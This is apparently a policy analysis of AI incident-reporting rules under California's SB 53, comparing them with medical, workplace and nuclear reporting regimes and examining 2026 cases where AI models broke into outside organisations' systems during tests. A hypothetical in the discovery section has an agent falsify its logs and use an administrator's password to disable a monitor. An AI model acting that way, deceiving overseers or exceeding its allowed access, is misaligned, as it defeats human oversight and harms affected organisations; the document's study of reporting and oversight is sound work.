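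The developer first decides whether an event qualifies. If its lawyers conclude it does not, the Office of Emergency Services has no report to review. In this case, OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That limit is reasonable for payroll theft, but much less so when a company's own models attack an outsider. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, said he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. According to the same article, Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and SB 53 did not cover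 those events either.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development to prevent models from bypassing a company's internal controls.

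Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, describes this as extending SB 53 to models that are still in training. That would be only partly a change, because the existing duty to report incidents already covers any frontier model, released or not, though a model early in training may not yet have passed the computing threshold. The larger gap is that the list of reportable events does not include breaking into another company's systems. In its published wording, OpenAI asks for a duty to monitor such conduct but does not expressly add a duty to report it. More monitoring would raise *R*, the share of matters that staff record, but to raise *L*, legislators would have to add such break-ins to the definition of a critical safety incident.

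OpenAI's proposed definition would also leave out some events. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. That incident would not qualify if the agents exposed no confidential information. An attack on the developer's own systems would not qualify either, because no third party is involved. The California Attorney General alleges that such an attack took place at OpenAI and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems. A definition based on unauthorised access to any system, with a threshold for seriousness, would cover these cases.

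The request is a considerable change in OpenAI's position, though not clearly the reversal that several news reports described. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and a year before the request, in an August 2025 letter to Newsom, it asked California to let other governments' rules stand in for its own by treating developers as compliant if they had signed the European Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency (OpenAI, 2025). Diario TI notes that the letter did not mention SB 53 by name, and so calls the new position a change of emphasis.

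The request came ten days before the end of the legislative session, which Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* dates to 31 August. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that by early October Newsom had signed two bills on AI safeguards and an executive order to speed up oversight. By then the attorney general had also subpoenaed OpenAI, and on 16 November he sued.

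The suit relies on California's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has tested the allegation, but even if the count is accurate, SB 53 would have required reports only on events that met its definition of a critical safety incident.

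## When a company counts as knowing about an incident

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, but does not define discovery. Its section on incident reports, as reproduced in the legal database CounselStack, does not specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's or how much that person has to understand. In a large company, the deadline can shift by a month depending on how those questions are answered.

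### From the engineer to the compliance office

Suppose a developer has an AI agent working on its internal software. On 1 March an engineer on the coding-tool team notices false entries in the agent's activity log. She thinks the logging software is faulty and files a ticket headed "logging bug". On 4 March a security analyst sees that the same agent has used an administrator's password to switch off a monitoring program. He assumes a colleague told it to do this and makes a note. The engineer's manager hears about both at a meeting on 9 March and realises that the agent has probably been deceiving the company. He tells no one outside his team while they look for the cause. The compliance office learns of it on 24 March, and on 2 April the company's lawyers conclude, correctly, that it is a critical safety incident.

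News of the event could have stopped at several points. If the engineer had thought the entries unimportant, she would not have filed a ticket. Her ticket is a record, but a colleague searching for safety incidents would not look under "logging bug". The manager could have fixed the fault without telling anyone outside his team. If he had missed the meeting, the engineer and the analyst would each still have known only half of the facts, and neither half is very alarming alone. In the model of completeness, an event that nobody recognises lowers *R*, the share of matters that staff record. The other failures lower *U*, the share of recorded matters that they pass upward.

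The deadline depends on which of these people can discover an incident on the company's behalf.

| If discovery means that | The 15 days start on | The report is due by |
|---|---|---|
| an employee notices the first sign | 1 March | 16 March |
| employees know the main facts between them | 4 March | 19 March |
| a manager understands what happened | 9 March | 24 March |
| the compliance office hears of it | 24 March | 8 April |
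| lawyers decide that it qualifies | 2 April | 17 April |

When the compliance office learns of the incident, the report is due that same day if the manager's knowledge counts as the company's, but is already eight days late if the engineer's does.

### What SB 53's wording supports

The date when lawyers decide that the event qualifies is the hardest to defend. SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident", which most naturally means learning what happened. Otherwise a company could postpone its deadline by delaying legal advice. The Act also lets a developer amend its report when it discovers more, so the first report need not wait for a full investigation. But the report must give the reasons the event qualifies, and somebody has to work those out before filing.

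The 24-hour warning instead applies once a developer "discovers that" an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so somebody has to recognise the danger as well as the event. If an engineer sees an agent take over an outside server and learns a week later that the server runs a hospital's ventilators, the 24 hours probably start when the engineer learns about the ventilators.

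An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the ordinary deadline as 15 days "of the incident". The 15 days would then begin with the agent's first false log entry, whether or not anyone saw it. But the enacted text counts from "discovering" the incident, and a court would follow the enacted text.

New York and Illinois are clearer about how much the developer has to know, because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the 72-hour reporting period. They still leave open whose belief counts. In the example, the manager could reasonably have held that belief on 9 March. If the manager's belief counts, the report would be due on 12 March, twelve days before the compliance office heard about the incident.

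Companies are filling the gap themselves. A January 2026 checklist for company lawyers on Mondaq advises them to define undefined terms that trigger deadlines, such as "discover". This is sensible, since employees need to know when to act. But a company that writes its own definition has an obvious reason to count from the date its compliance office learned of an incident rather than the date an engineer did, and its definition would not bind a court. The checklist also recommends procedures for escalating incidents and a single executive in charge of compliance. Staff would then know whom to inform, but the company could also more easily argue that it had discovered nothing until that executive knew.

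Outsiders have had little means of learning what developers do. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had escalation thresholds, response leads and staff on call, but did not say what the thresholds were. SB 53 was not yet in force then, so the companies may have written more since. The Act now requires a large developer's framework to cover how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the framework would be a natural place to publish a definition of discovery.

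### The rules for medical devices and medicines

The United States has a much fuller rule for medical device manufacturers. They must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions within 30 calendar days of becoming aware of them, and the information can come "from any source", according to *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. For these 30-day reports, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a manufacturer in the rule as aware when any of its employees has information that reasonably suggests a reportable event has occurred.

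The definition depends on the information an employee has, so the reporting period can start before she recognises what that information means. Under an AI law on this model, the period would start on 1 March if the false log entries would have suggested deception to a reasonable person, even though the engineer called them a bug. If they would have looked like an ordinary fault, it would start later. The rule therefore covers some events that staff have misread or misnamed, but it leaves room to argue about what the information suggested.

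Companies objected when FDA proposed the "any employee" rule. The agency replied in *Medical Devices; Medical Device User Facility and Manufacturer Reporting, Certification and Registration* (1995) that manufacturers could train all their staff to forward information about incidents immediately to the person responsible for reports. A receptionist who takes a call about a broken pump has to pass it on but doesn't have to decide whether the law covers it.

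FDA accepted a narrower trigger for one kind of urgent report. A manufacturer has five working days to report that an event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The five days start only when the need for action becomes clear to someone who manages technical, scientific or regulatory staff, or whose job includes handling reports of harm. The agency reasoned that some employees, such as non-technical staff, could not be expected to recognize that need. But when FDA has asked in writing for five-day reports on a type of event, any employee's knowledge is enough, because the company can tell everyone what to look for.

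This division would suit SB 53 fairly well. Any employee's knowledge could start the 15-day clock, while the 24-hour clock could start only when someone able to judge the danger learns of the incident. A company could then delay the 24-hour warning by keeping bad news from its senior staff. The device rule reduces this risk a little by counting what managers learn from "any trend analysis", so a series of small faults can start the five-day clock even if no single fault would.

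Under Module VI of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)*, a company has 15 days to report a suspected serious side effect. The clock can start as soon as any member of its staff, including a sales representative, or a contractual partner has four pieces of information: an identifiable patient, an identifiable source, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. Nobody has to establish first that the medicine caused the reaction. Applying this checklist takes less judgement than the American test of what information "reasonably suggests". An AI version might ask for the model, the approximate date, the person who noticed and the kind of incident suspected.

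Both regimes also treat some outsiders' knowledge as the company's own. The FDA counts independent technicians as employees when a manufacturer contracts them to service its devices. SB 53 has no such provision, which matters when outside testers are the first to see an event.

Neither rule covers an alert that no person has read. AI developers increasingly use software, including other AI models, to monitor their agents, and a monitor might flag the false log entries days before anyone opens the alert. Starting the reporting period at every alert would be too strict, because monitors raise many false alarms. A legislator could instead give staff a fixed time to read the most serious alerts, and start the reporting period when they read one or when that time runs out.

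### Facts split between two employees

On 4 March the engineer and the security analyst knew the main facts between them, though neither knew enough alone. The device rule probably would not count this as awareness, because it depends on what information "an employee" has. In a case about bank reports, an American court has taken a broader view of what counts as a company's knowledge.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report cash withdrawals. Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than that in one visit by giving a teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000. The trial judge told the jury to add up what the employees knew, so that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and another knew a different part, the bank knew both. The appeals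 court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff as they divide their work, and that the company's knowledge is the sum of those pieces.

Lawyers call this the doctrine of collective knowledge, and later courts have been wary of it. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington set aside a verdict under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, because the trial judge had given the jury a similar instruction. The court worried that adding up what innocent employees knew could make a company guilty of knowing deceit when nobody in it knew that a claim was false. It also noted that the Bank of New England jury had separate evidence that the bank had acted wilfully.

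That criticism applies less strongly to a reporting deadline. A court can find that a company lied only if somebody meant to deceive, and combining two people's innocent thoughts does not establish that intent. It takes less to show that a company had the facts, and SB 53's duty to report does not depend on bad intent. Still, "discovering" an incident suggests that somebody has understood it. On 4 March, nobody in the example had understood that the agent was deceiving the company, so a judge could well decide that the company had not yet discovered the incident.

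A better rule might start the reporting period when a reasonably organised company would have connected the facts. The court would then ask why nobody had connected a product ticket and a security note about the same agent, and how long that should have taken. If both teams used one incident register, it might have taken a day. The rule would give developers a reason to keep such a register, but it could also lead a cautious lawyer to discourage employees from writing things down. It would therefore work best alongside a duty to keep records.

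### The unassessed reports at Roche

A company can hold a lot of information that hasn't reached the people who report it, as a case from the medicines industry shows. According to Pharmafile, Britain's medicines regulator carried out a routine inspection of the Swiss drug company Roche in January and February 2012. At the time, Roche identified about 80,000 reports that nobody had assessed for possible side effects to report to the European authorities. That June, the European Medicines Agency announced that 15,161 of them were reports of deaths.

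The reports came from a US programme, sponsored by Roche, that helped patients with insurance and payment. Staff recorded every death among participating patients, whatever the cause, partly to manage reimbursement and to stop or redirect shipments of medicine. Each death was also a possible safety report. The medicines came from Genentech, Roche's American subsidiary, and the reports had never entered Roche's global safety database, according to *European drug agency criticises Roche for failing to report adverse reactions* (Wise, 2012).

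The death count is weak evidence about the safety of the medicines, because Genentech makes cancer treatments and many of the patients may have died of their disease. The European Medicines Agency said it was not known whether the deaths had any causal link to the medicines, and that authorities might have received some of the reports by other routes, such as from doctors. It also listed separate failings in how around 23,000 suspected reactions and around 600 cases from clinical trials were evaluated and reported.

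The true number of missing reports is uncertain. A Roche spokesman later said the figure of 80,000 had come down to about 23,000, according to Fox News' *European Union clears Roche drugs after probe into lax safety reports*. PharmaTimes' *Roche Kadcyla OK, drugs cleared as safe after EU probe* gives Roche's count of fatal events among them as 13,000. But the regulator had originally listed 80,000 unassessed reports and 23,000 suspected reactions as separate groups, so the later figure may not be a simple correction of the first.

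Regulators ordered Roche to assess every report from the programme and to submit all known reportable events immediately. They then reviewed nineteen medicines authorised for the whole EU and various others authorised nationally. The European Medicines Agency concluded that the additional data revealed no important new safety concerns, but Roche could not have known this before assessing the reports.

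The legal case took much longer. In October 2012 the agency opened an inquiry that could have led to a fine of up to 5 per cent of Roche's annual EU turnover. It was the first case under the EU's rules on such penalties, according to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis' *Roche Avoids Sanctions under EU Penalties Regulation* (2017). Investigators finished one report in 2014, and the European Commission sent the file back for more work in 2015. In December 2017 the Commission closed the case "without penalty", as its *Pharma investigations* (2017) puts it. The European Medicines Agency's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche* reports that the Commission was satisfied with the company's remedial actions and that Roche had accepted all the inspection findings.

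Roche also went to court over a second inspection in late 2013. In *Roche v SOS for Health*, the High Court judge Carr (2014) summarised the company's claim that the British regulator had gathered evidence for the penalty case without saying so, and so deprived Roche of the chance to take legal advice or invoke its right to silence. But an inspector looking for missing reports needs staff to talk freely, and they will be less inclined to do so if their answers may lead to a fine.

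For AI, the case mainly shows the limits of a reporting deadline. Under the present European rule, the deadline would have started once the programme's staff, or a contractor running it, had the four basic facts about a suspected serious reaction. The rule would have made the reports late without alerting the safety department to them. The authorities learned of them through an inspection, and SB 53 gives California no power to inspect. An AI developer could have the same kind of gap if its billing staff closed accounts for "unusual usage" and some of those customers were using the model to plan attacks. The company would hold the records under a heading that its safety team never searches.

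### The Medicare files in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it to the government on 10 September. Going by these dates, one to three months passed before the company knew what its agent had done. This differs from the Roche case, where employees had received the information but the safety department had not assessed it.

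A 15-day deadline that starts with discovery would not affect that first gap. It would apply only to the second, between OpenAI learning of the event and reporting it to the government, which lasted between 10 and 40 days. OpenAI would have met the deadline only if it learned of the event on or after 26 August. It would have missed a five-day deadline, such as Europe's for serious cybersecurity breaches, whichever day in August it learned of the event.

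The month also assumes that the company learns things all at once, as a single person would. If an engineer had noticed an odd connection to an Australian server in July, a rule based on any employee's knowledge might have started the clock then. If the evidence had been in the agent's activity log since June, no rule based on human knowledge would have started the clock until somebody read it. To shorten the wait, a law would have to require developers to look for such evidence, for example by reviewing within a week the logs of agents with internet access. In any case, opening the files would probably not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53.

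Europe's Code of Practice partly creates such a duty to look for incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories agree to follow media reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which may review their reports, but it does not require a developer to search for incidents outside the company.

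### Whether broad triggers produce too many reports

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, makes the developers' case against letting too many events and too many people trigger a report. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), it argues that overly broad definitions can generate so many reports that officials miss the serious ones. It adds that companies interpret vague definitions differently, which makes their reports hard to compare. The Forum would leave near misses and early signs mainly to voluntary sharing, which it fears broad mandatory triggers would discourage.

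The first part of the argument depends on how well officials can sort the reports they receive. Suppose a narrow rule brings 20 reports a year, 8 of them serious, and a broad rule brings 200, 10 of them serious. If officials have time to study 50 reports and choose them at random, they would study all 8 serious ones under the narrow rule but only 2 or 3 under the broad one. If a quick first reading lets them pick out 9 of the 10 serious reports, the broad rule is better.

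The history of medical device reporting suggests that a regulator can at least handle a large volume of reports. In 1995 the FDA was already receiving over 100,000 a year and expected about 150,000 in the first year of its new rule. It dropped a proposal that manufacturers analyse trends in their own reports, partly because it could do this by computer at relatively low cost. But a regulator that can receive and store reports may still fail to spot the dangerous device among them, and California's office has far less experience with AI than the FDA had with devices.

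For now, California is more likely to receive too few incident reports than too many. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, and counting any employee's knowledge as the company's would not widen that definition. It would only start the reporting period earlier, though some companies might then file doubtful cases as a precaution. The state's first annual summary of incident reports is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary will be anonymous and aggregated, but it should give some idea of how many reports the state receives.

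The Frontier Model Forum's point about voluntary sharing is stronger. It warns that companies would "rationally limit what they share" if sharing created reporting duties. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. Suppose an engineer at one company tells an engineer at another that the second company's model can evade its monitors. If any employee's knowledge starts the reporting deadline, the second company may prefer its engineers not to attend meetings where they could hear such things. A law could reduce this fear by excluding near misses from mandatory reporting, or by protecting a company from penalties if it investigates promptly after a warning. It would be harder to justify excluding actual incidents just because the company first heard about them from a competitor.

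The Forum also objects to deadlines so short that companies must report before they understand the cause. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because it requires only a short, plain statement, which the developer can amend later. Even 72 hours is enough to write that an agent disabled a monitor and that the company does not yet know why.

### The anonymous staff channel

If a manager doesn't pass on news of an incident, the engineer who saw it may be the only person who can escalate it. SB 53 therefore requires large frontier developers to set up an internal channel through which certain employees can report anonymously. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act's transparency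 rules. The company must update her monthly on its response and give its board a quarterly report on all disclosures and responses.

In the example, a message to the channel on 10 March would bypass the manager. It would also give the people running the channel a written account of the event, making it hard for the developer to claim later that it had not discovered the event by then.

The Act leaves it unclear whether the engineer could use the channel. It gives access to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A broad reading includes anyone with some responsibility for information security, including the analyst, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. An engineer who builds a coding tool falls somewhere in between, and LawAI expects that a court may have to settle the question.

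An employee outside this group has some protection under California's general employment law if she reports a breach of the law to the authorities or to someone in the company with power to investigate. She could tell the Attorney General that the developer had missed its reporting deadline, provided she had reasonable cause to believe it. But it is hard to judge whether the deadline has passed, because "discovering" is vague. If the reporting period started with her ticket on 1 March, the company is in breach on 17 March, but if it started with the compliance office, the company has until 8 April. She may also not know whether the company has already filed, since incident reports are exempt from public records requests. LawAI suggests this gives developers a reason to tell staff about their reports, so that employees do not go to the Attorney General needlessly.

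Anonymity may be weak in practice. If only fifteen people can use the channel and three of them knew about the agent, the company can probably guess who wrote the report, and the Act does not expressly forbid it from trying. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. If she had an honest but poorly supported fear, she could use the channel properly and still have no claim under that provision if the company identified and dismissed her. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. Employees can also sue for damages, which is likely to worry a large developer more than the fine.

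Contractors and outside evaluators do not get these protections, although developers often use them to test models for dangers. According to LawAI, a contractor who works full time for one developer over a long period might persuade a court to treat him as an employee, but he would have to report before knowing whether the court would agree. In the device industry, a contracted technician's knowledge can start the manufacturer's reporting clock even if he tells nobody. Under SB 53, a contracted tester who sees a model deceive its developer has no clear power to start the clock and no protection if he reports what he saw.

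## Incidents and tests at contractors and outside evaluators

Much of what a developer would need to report happens at other companies. Developers pay outside firms to test their models, rate the models' answers and supply computers. Other firms buy access to the models to build their own products. Each of these firms can learn things that never reach the developer.

| Outside party | What its staff can see | How the developer could miss it |
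|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, which tests models for dangerous abilities | What a model does in the test environment, including things outside the set task | The developer gets a score and a summary, and nobody reads the full logs |
| Data-labelling firm, whose workers write and rate answers for training | Dangerous or deceptive answers among thousands of ordinary ones | The worker gives the answer a low rating and moves on |
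| Cloud host, which runs the computers | Logins, network traffic and faults on machines that hold the model | The host treats odd traffic as its customer's own business |
| Firm that builds a product on the model | Its customers' complaints and the ways they get round its filters | The firm repairs its product and has no reason to tell anyone |

Sometimes no single person at the outside firm sees enough to raise an alarm. Suppose a labelling firm has 200 workers who each rate 500 answers a week, and one answer in 10,000 shows the model trying to mislead its user. The firm receives about ten such answers a week, but each worker sees one about every twenty weeks and will probably take it for a fluke. The developer will hear of the pattern only if someone at the firm collects these cases and has been told to pass them on.

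### What changes when outsiders are only testing

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) does not count handing over a model mainly for development or evaluation as deployment, so a developer can send an unreleased model to an evaluator or a labelling firm without publishing a transparency report. The exclusion does not cover a firm that builds products on the model, because that firm receives the model for use. Cloud hosts are harder to classify. A host that sells access to the model has clearly received it for use, but one that only keeps the machines running probably has not.

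The developer must still follow its framework and report critical safety incidents, wherever they happen. If it later releases the model, its transparency report must mention the outside evaluators' involvement. A sentence naming two firms and the subjects they tested would probably be enough, even if the model had attacked a real company during one of the tests.

The confidential summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services also may not cover outside tests. They concern risks from "internal use" of the developer's models, but SB 53 does not define that term. A test on an evaluator's computers is not deployment, and a developer could argue that it isn't internal use either. Legislators could close this gap by defining internal use to include work that contractors do for the developer.

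### The tests at Irregular

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google all involved Irregular, a firm that assesses unreleased models for leading developers. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies on a simulated network, but the test environment had an internet connection that should not have been open.

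After the Hugging Face break-in became public, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six runs and three models, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

| Developer | Date of the events | Discovery | Public disclosure | Responsibility, in the developer's account |
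|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July | A misunderstanding with Irregular; Anthropic is making repairs as if it alone were responsible |
| Meta | Not known | Not known, but probably by late July | 5 August | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | May | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September | The model acted properly; its testing partner has changed its processes |

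Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) gives Meta's disclosure date, and Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson blaming Irregular. The late-July date for Meta is inferred from an Irregular spokesperson's statement that Irregular notified all "relevant labs" then. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that statement and Google's confirmation that its model had entered three companies' systems.

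Irregular gave its own account in August, in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The company names "human oversight" as one cause, saying its engineers had picked a name for a fictional company without noticing that it matched a real domain. It also promises to agree each test's set-up and assumptions more clearly with its customers. An anonymous source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. That fits Anthropic's account of a misunderstanding better than Meta's, which blames Irregular alone.

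Nobody outside Irregular can say how many organisations were affected. Anthropic and Google each disclosed three break-ins, and Meta disclosed one. OpenAI acknowledged another during an Irregular test, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. These eight break-ins may have had fewer than eight victims, because Irregular wrote that models from several customers had targeted the same real domain. Each developer knows its own cases, but Irregular can compare them all and has not published a total.

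### Who would have had to report

Assuming Irregular has trained no frontier model, none of the current laws would have required it to report, because they all put the duty on the company that developed the model.

The developers probably did not have to report under SB 53 either, because nobody has described harm of the kinds it lists. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape the test environment, so nothing in its account suggests that a model deceived its developer to get round controls. Developers probably would not have to report such incidents in New York or Illinois once those states' laws apply. Irregular could have reported to California as a member of the public, but did not have to.

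Europe's rules are the most likely to have required a report. If a break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, a developer that had signed the Code of Practice would have had five days to tell the AI Office. Anthropic would have had until 29 July, the day before it published its account. Google's deadline would have fallen around the start of August. The rules apply to developers of models on the European market, so much would depend on which models were involved. One of Anthropic's three was an internal research model, and Google did not name its version. Meta has not signed the Code, so the five-day deadline would not have applied to it.

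### Making the developer answer for its contractors

One way to assign the reporting duty is to put it on the developer and let the developer bind its suppliers by contract. SB 53 works this way by default. A contract might require an evaluator to report any unexpected behaviour within 24 hours, keep its logs for a year and impose the same terms on its own subcontractors. The state then deals with one company, which knows the model and has the most to lose from a bad report.

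A contract can only require a firm to report what its staff notice. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection until Anthropic's review in July. A clause on "unexpected internet access" would have helped little, since the two companies had different expectations about access. The events were also hard to spot. Irregular said they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. Anthropic's six runs work out to about one in 23,500. Monitoring software flags attacks, but nearly everything a model does in a hacking test looks like an attack. A useful contract would have made someone responsible for reading the logs and given them enough time to do it. Irregular typically has to finish its evaluations in 48 to 72 hours.

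Google's case shows a different weakness. If only the buyer has a duty to report, the supplier has done its part once it tells the buyer, and the buyer decides what anyone else learns. Google learned of the May break-ins in late July but decided that they did not warrant disclosure, because the model had done no damage and had stopped after detecting its mistake. ANI's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google told the affected companies and federal authorities, and went public only after The Wall Street Journal asked questions.

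### Making the supervisor keep the record

The US federal rule on workplace-injury records, 29 CFR 1904.31, instead requires an employer to record injuries to the people it supervises day to day, including those on another company's payroll. If a hired scaffolder breaks his arm at a refinery, the company whose foreman directs him records the injury, whether that is the refinery or the scaffolding firm. This avoids counting one injury twice and gives the job to somebody close enough to know what happened.

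The drawback is that a dangerous site's own record may omit people hurt there. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) called it the worst American industrial accident since 1990. All 15 dead were contractors, and The Texas Tribune found that none of their deaths appeared in the federal government's annual tally for the refining industry.

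The tally was separate from the refinery's own injury log. Under the supervision rule, BP had to log the deaths only if it directed those workers' daily tasks. Otherwise, the firms that employed and supervised the workers had to log them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics began tracking contractors' deaths at refineries in 2011, six years after the explosion, but according to The Texas Tribune, the bureau still misses some.

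Injury counts had also influenced how people judged the refinery before the explosion. ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) reports that investigators found most attention had gone to the injury rate, while the management of major hazards had serious deficiencies. The injury counts left out contractors, but even a full count of slips and falls would be a poor measure of the chance of an explosion. Safety+Health's *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’* reports that the investigators also criticised the federal workplace-safety agency, OSHA, for concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. Under that policy, a company that contracts out its most dangerous work could have a better record and fewer inspections.

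AI developers could produce the same effect without concealing anything. Suppose a developer runs 900 tests itself and has one incident, while contractors run 100 riskier tests and have four. A report covering only the tests that the developer's own staff supervised would give an incident rate of about 0.1 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent across all the tests. The developer should state both figures, or at least say how many contractor tests it left out.

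It is also hard to tell who supervised the tests at Irregular. Irregular built the environment and chose the fictional targets, while Anthropic supplied the model and the instructions stating that it had no internet access. Because nobody watched the tests hour by hour, each company could honestly believe that the other was in charge. A supervision rule for AI would need to name the responsible party before each test, perhaps the one with the power to stop it.

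### Putting the duty on every supplier

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *10 CFR Part 21* extends the reporting duty to suppliers. Both nuclear plants and the companies that make their parts must report defects in parts that keep a reactor safe. The rule also has sections on purchasing documents, inspection and record-keeping, and criminal penalties, so the regulator does not have to rely on contracts alone.

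Part 21 covers defects that could create a serious hazard, even if they have not yet done so. Suppose a bad design causes one of a plant's four cooling pumps to fail, but the other three keep the reactor safe. The plant generally need not report the failure under the Commission's separate rules on events, because the cooling system still worked. It should still report the defect under Part 21, since other plants may have four pumps of the same design.

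That distinction did not hold in practice. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (2011) examined the plant operators, the buyers in this arrangement. The Commission's staff had found 24 event reports, filed over about ten months, that pointed to defects nobody had reported under Part 21. The auditors found 11 apparent cases in an overlapping period. The staff agreed on five and rejected or could not settle the rest. Companies running at least 28 per cent of the country's reactors told the regulator about defects only when the rules on events also required a report.

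Those companies were relying on a 1991 revision of Part 21, which the Commission made to reduce duplicate reports. An operator that evaluated a defect and reported it under the event rules no longer had to report it again under Part 21. Under the notice explaining the change, an operator also satisfied Part 21 if it evaluated an event and found that it was not reportable under the event rules. Many operators therefore filed neither report.

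The regulator's staff shared some of the confusion. One inspector stationed at a plant thought Part 21 was more the vendor's job than the plant's. The routine inspection programme did not require anyone to check defect reports, and the Commission had not fined an operator over one in at least eight years. *Status of Recommendations* (Dingbaum, 2014) records that three of the auditors' five recommendations still lacked final action in 2014. A later *Status of Recommendations* (Ordaz, 2017) refers to recommendations that were open six years after the audit.

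The audit did not measure how well the suppliers themselves reported, so it gives no reason to drop their duty to report. It does show that giving several parties a duty to report achieves little when each can find a reason to leave the report to someone else and inspectors do not check.

The idea of a defect still suits AI evaluation well. Irregular's environment was like a faulty pump design, because several developers were using it and a flaw found by one mattered to all of them. Under a rule like Part 21, Irregular would have had to report the open connection when it learned of it, even if no model had yet attacked anybody. The warning spread quickly anyway. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and the other developers heard before the end of the month. But that depended on Anthropic choosing to review its tests and on Irregular choosing to warn its other customers.

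### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has proposed requiring evaluators to report certain risks themselves. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for each frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Politico reported on 16 October that the company had since shown members of Congress a draft federal bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

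The damage and casualty thresholds match those in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but the risk would have to be imminent as well as foreseeable. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill would separately require developers to report major safety incidents to the department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), which describes the bill as an early, private draft. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that the bill would override state rules on incident reporting, public risk disclosure and outside audits.

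The draft would fill a gap, because no current state law requires an evaluator to warn the government about a danger it finds in a client's model. But the 72 hours it allows for the warning start only when the assessment ends. Europe's Code recommends at least twenty business days of access to the model, which is about four weeks. An evaluator who found an imminent danger in the first week of such an assessment could lawfully wait three more weeks to finish it and then take another three days. Starting the 72 hours when the evaluator has good grounds to believe the risk exists would fix this.

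The threshold would also have excluded the break-ins at Irregular, so Irregular would have had nothing to report as an evaluator. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused damage or deaths on the draft's scale, and nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that such harm was imminent. If the draft defines a developer's incident as narrowly as SB 53 does, the developers would have had nothing to report either, and the state rules that legislators might have broadened would be gone.

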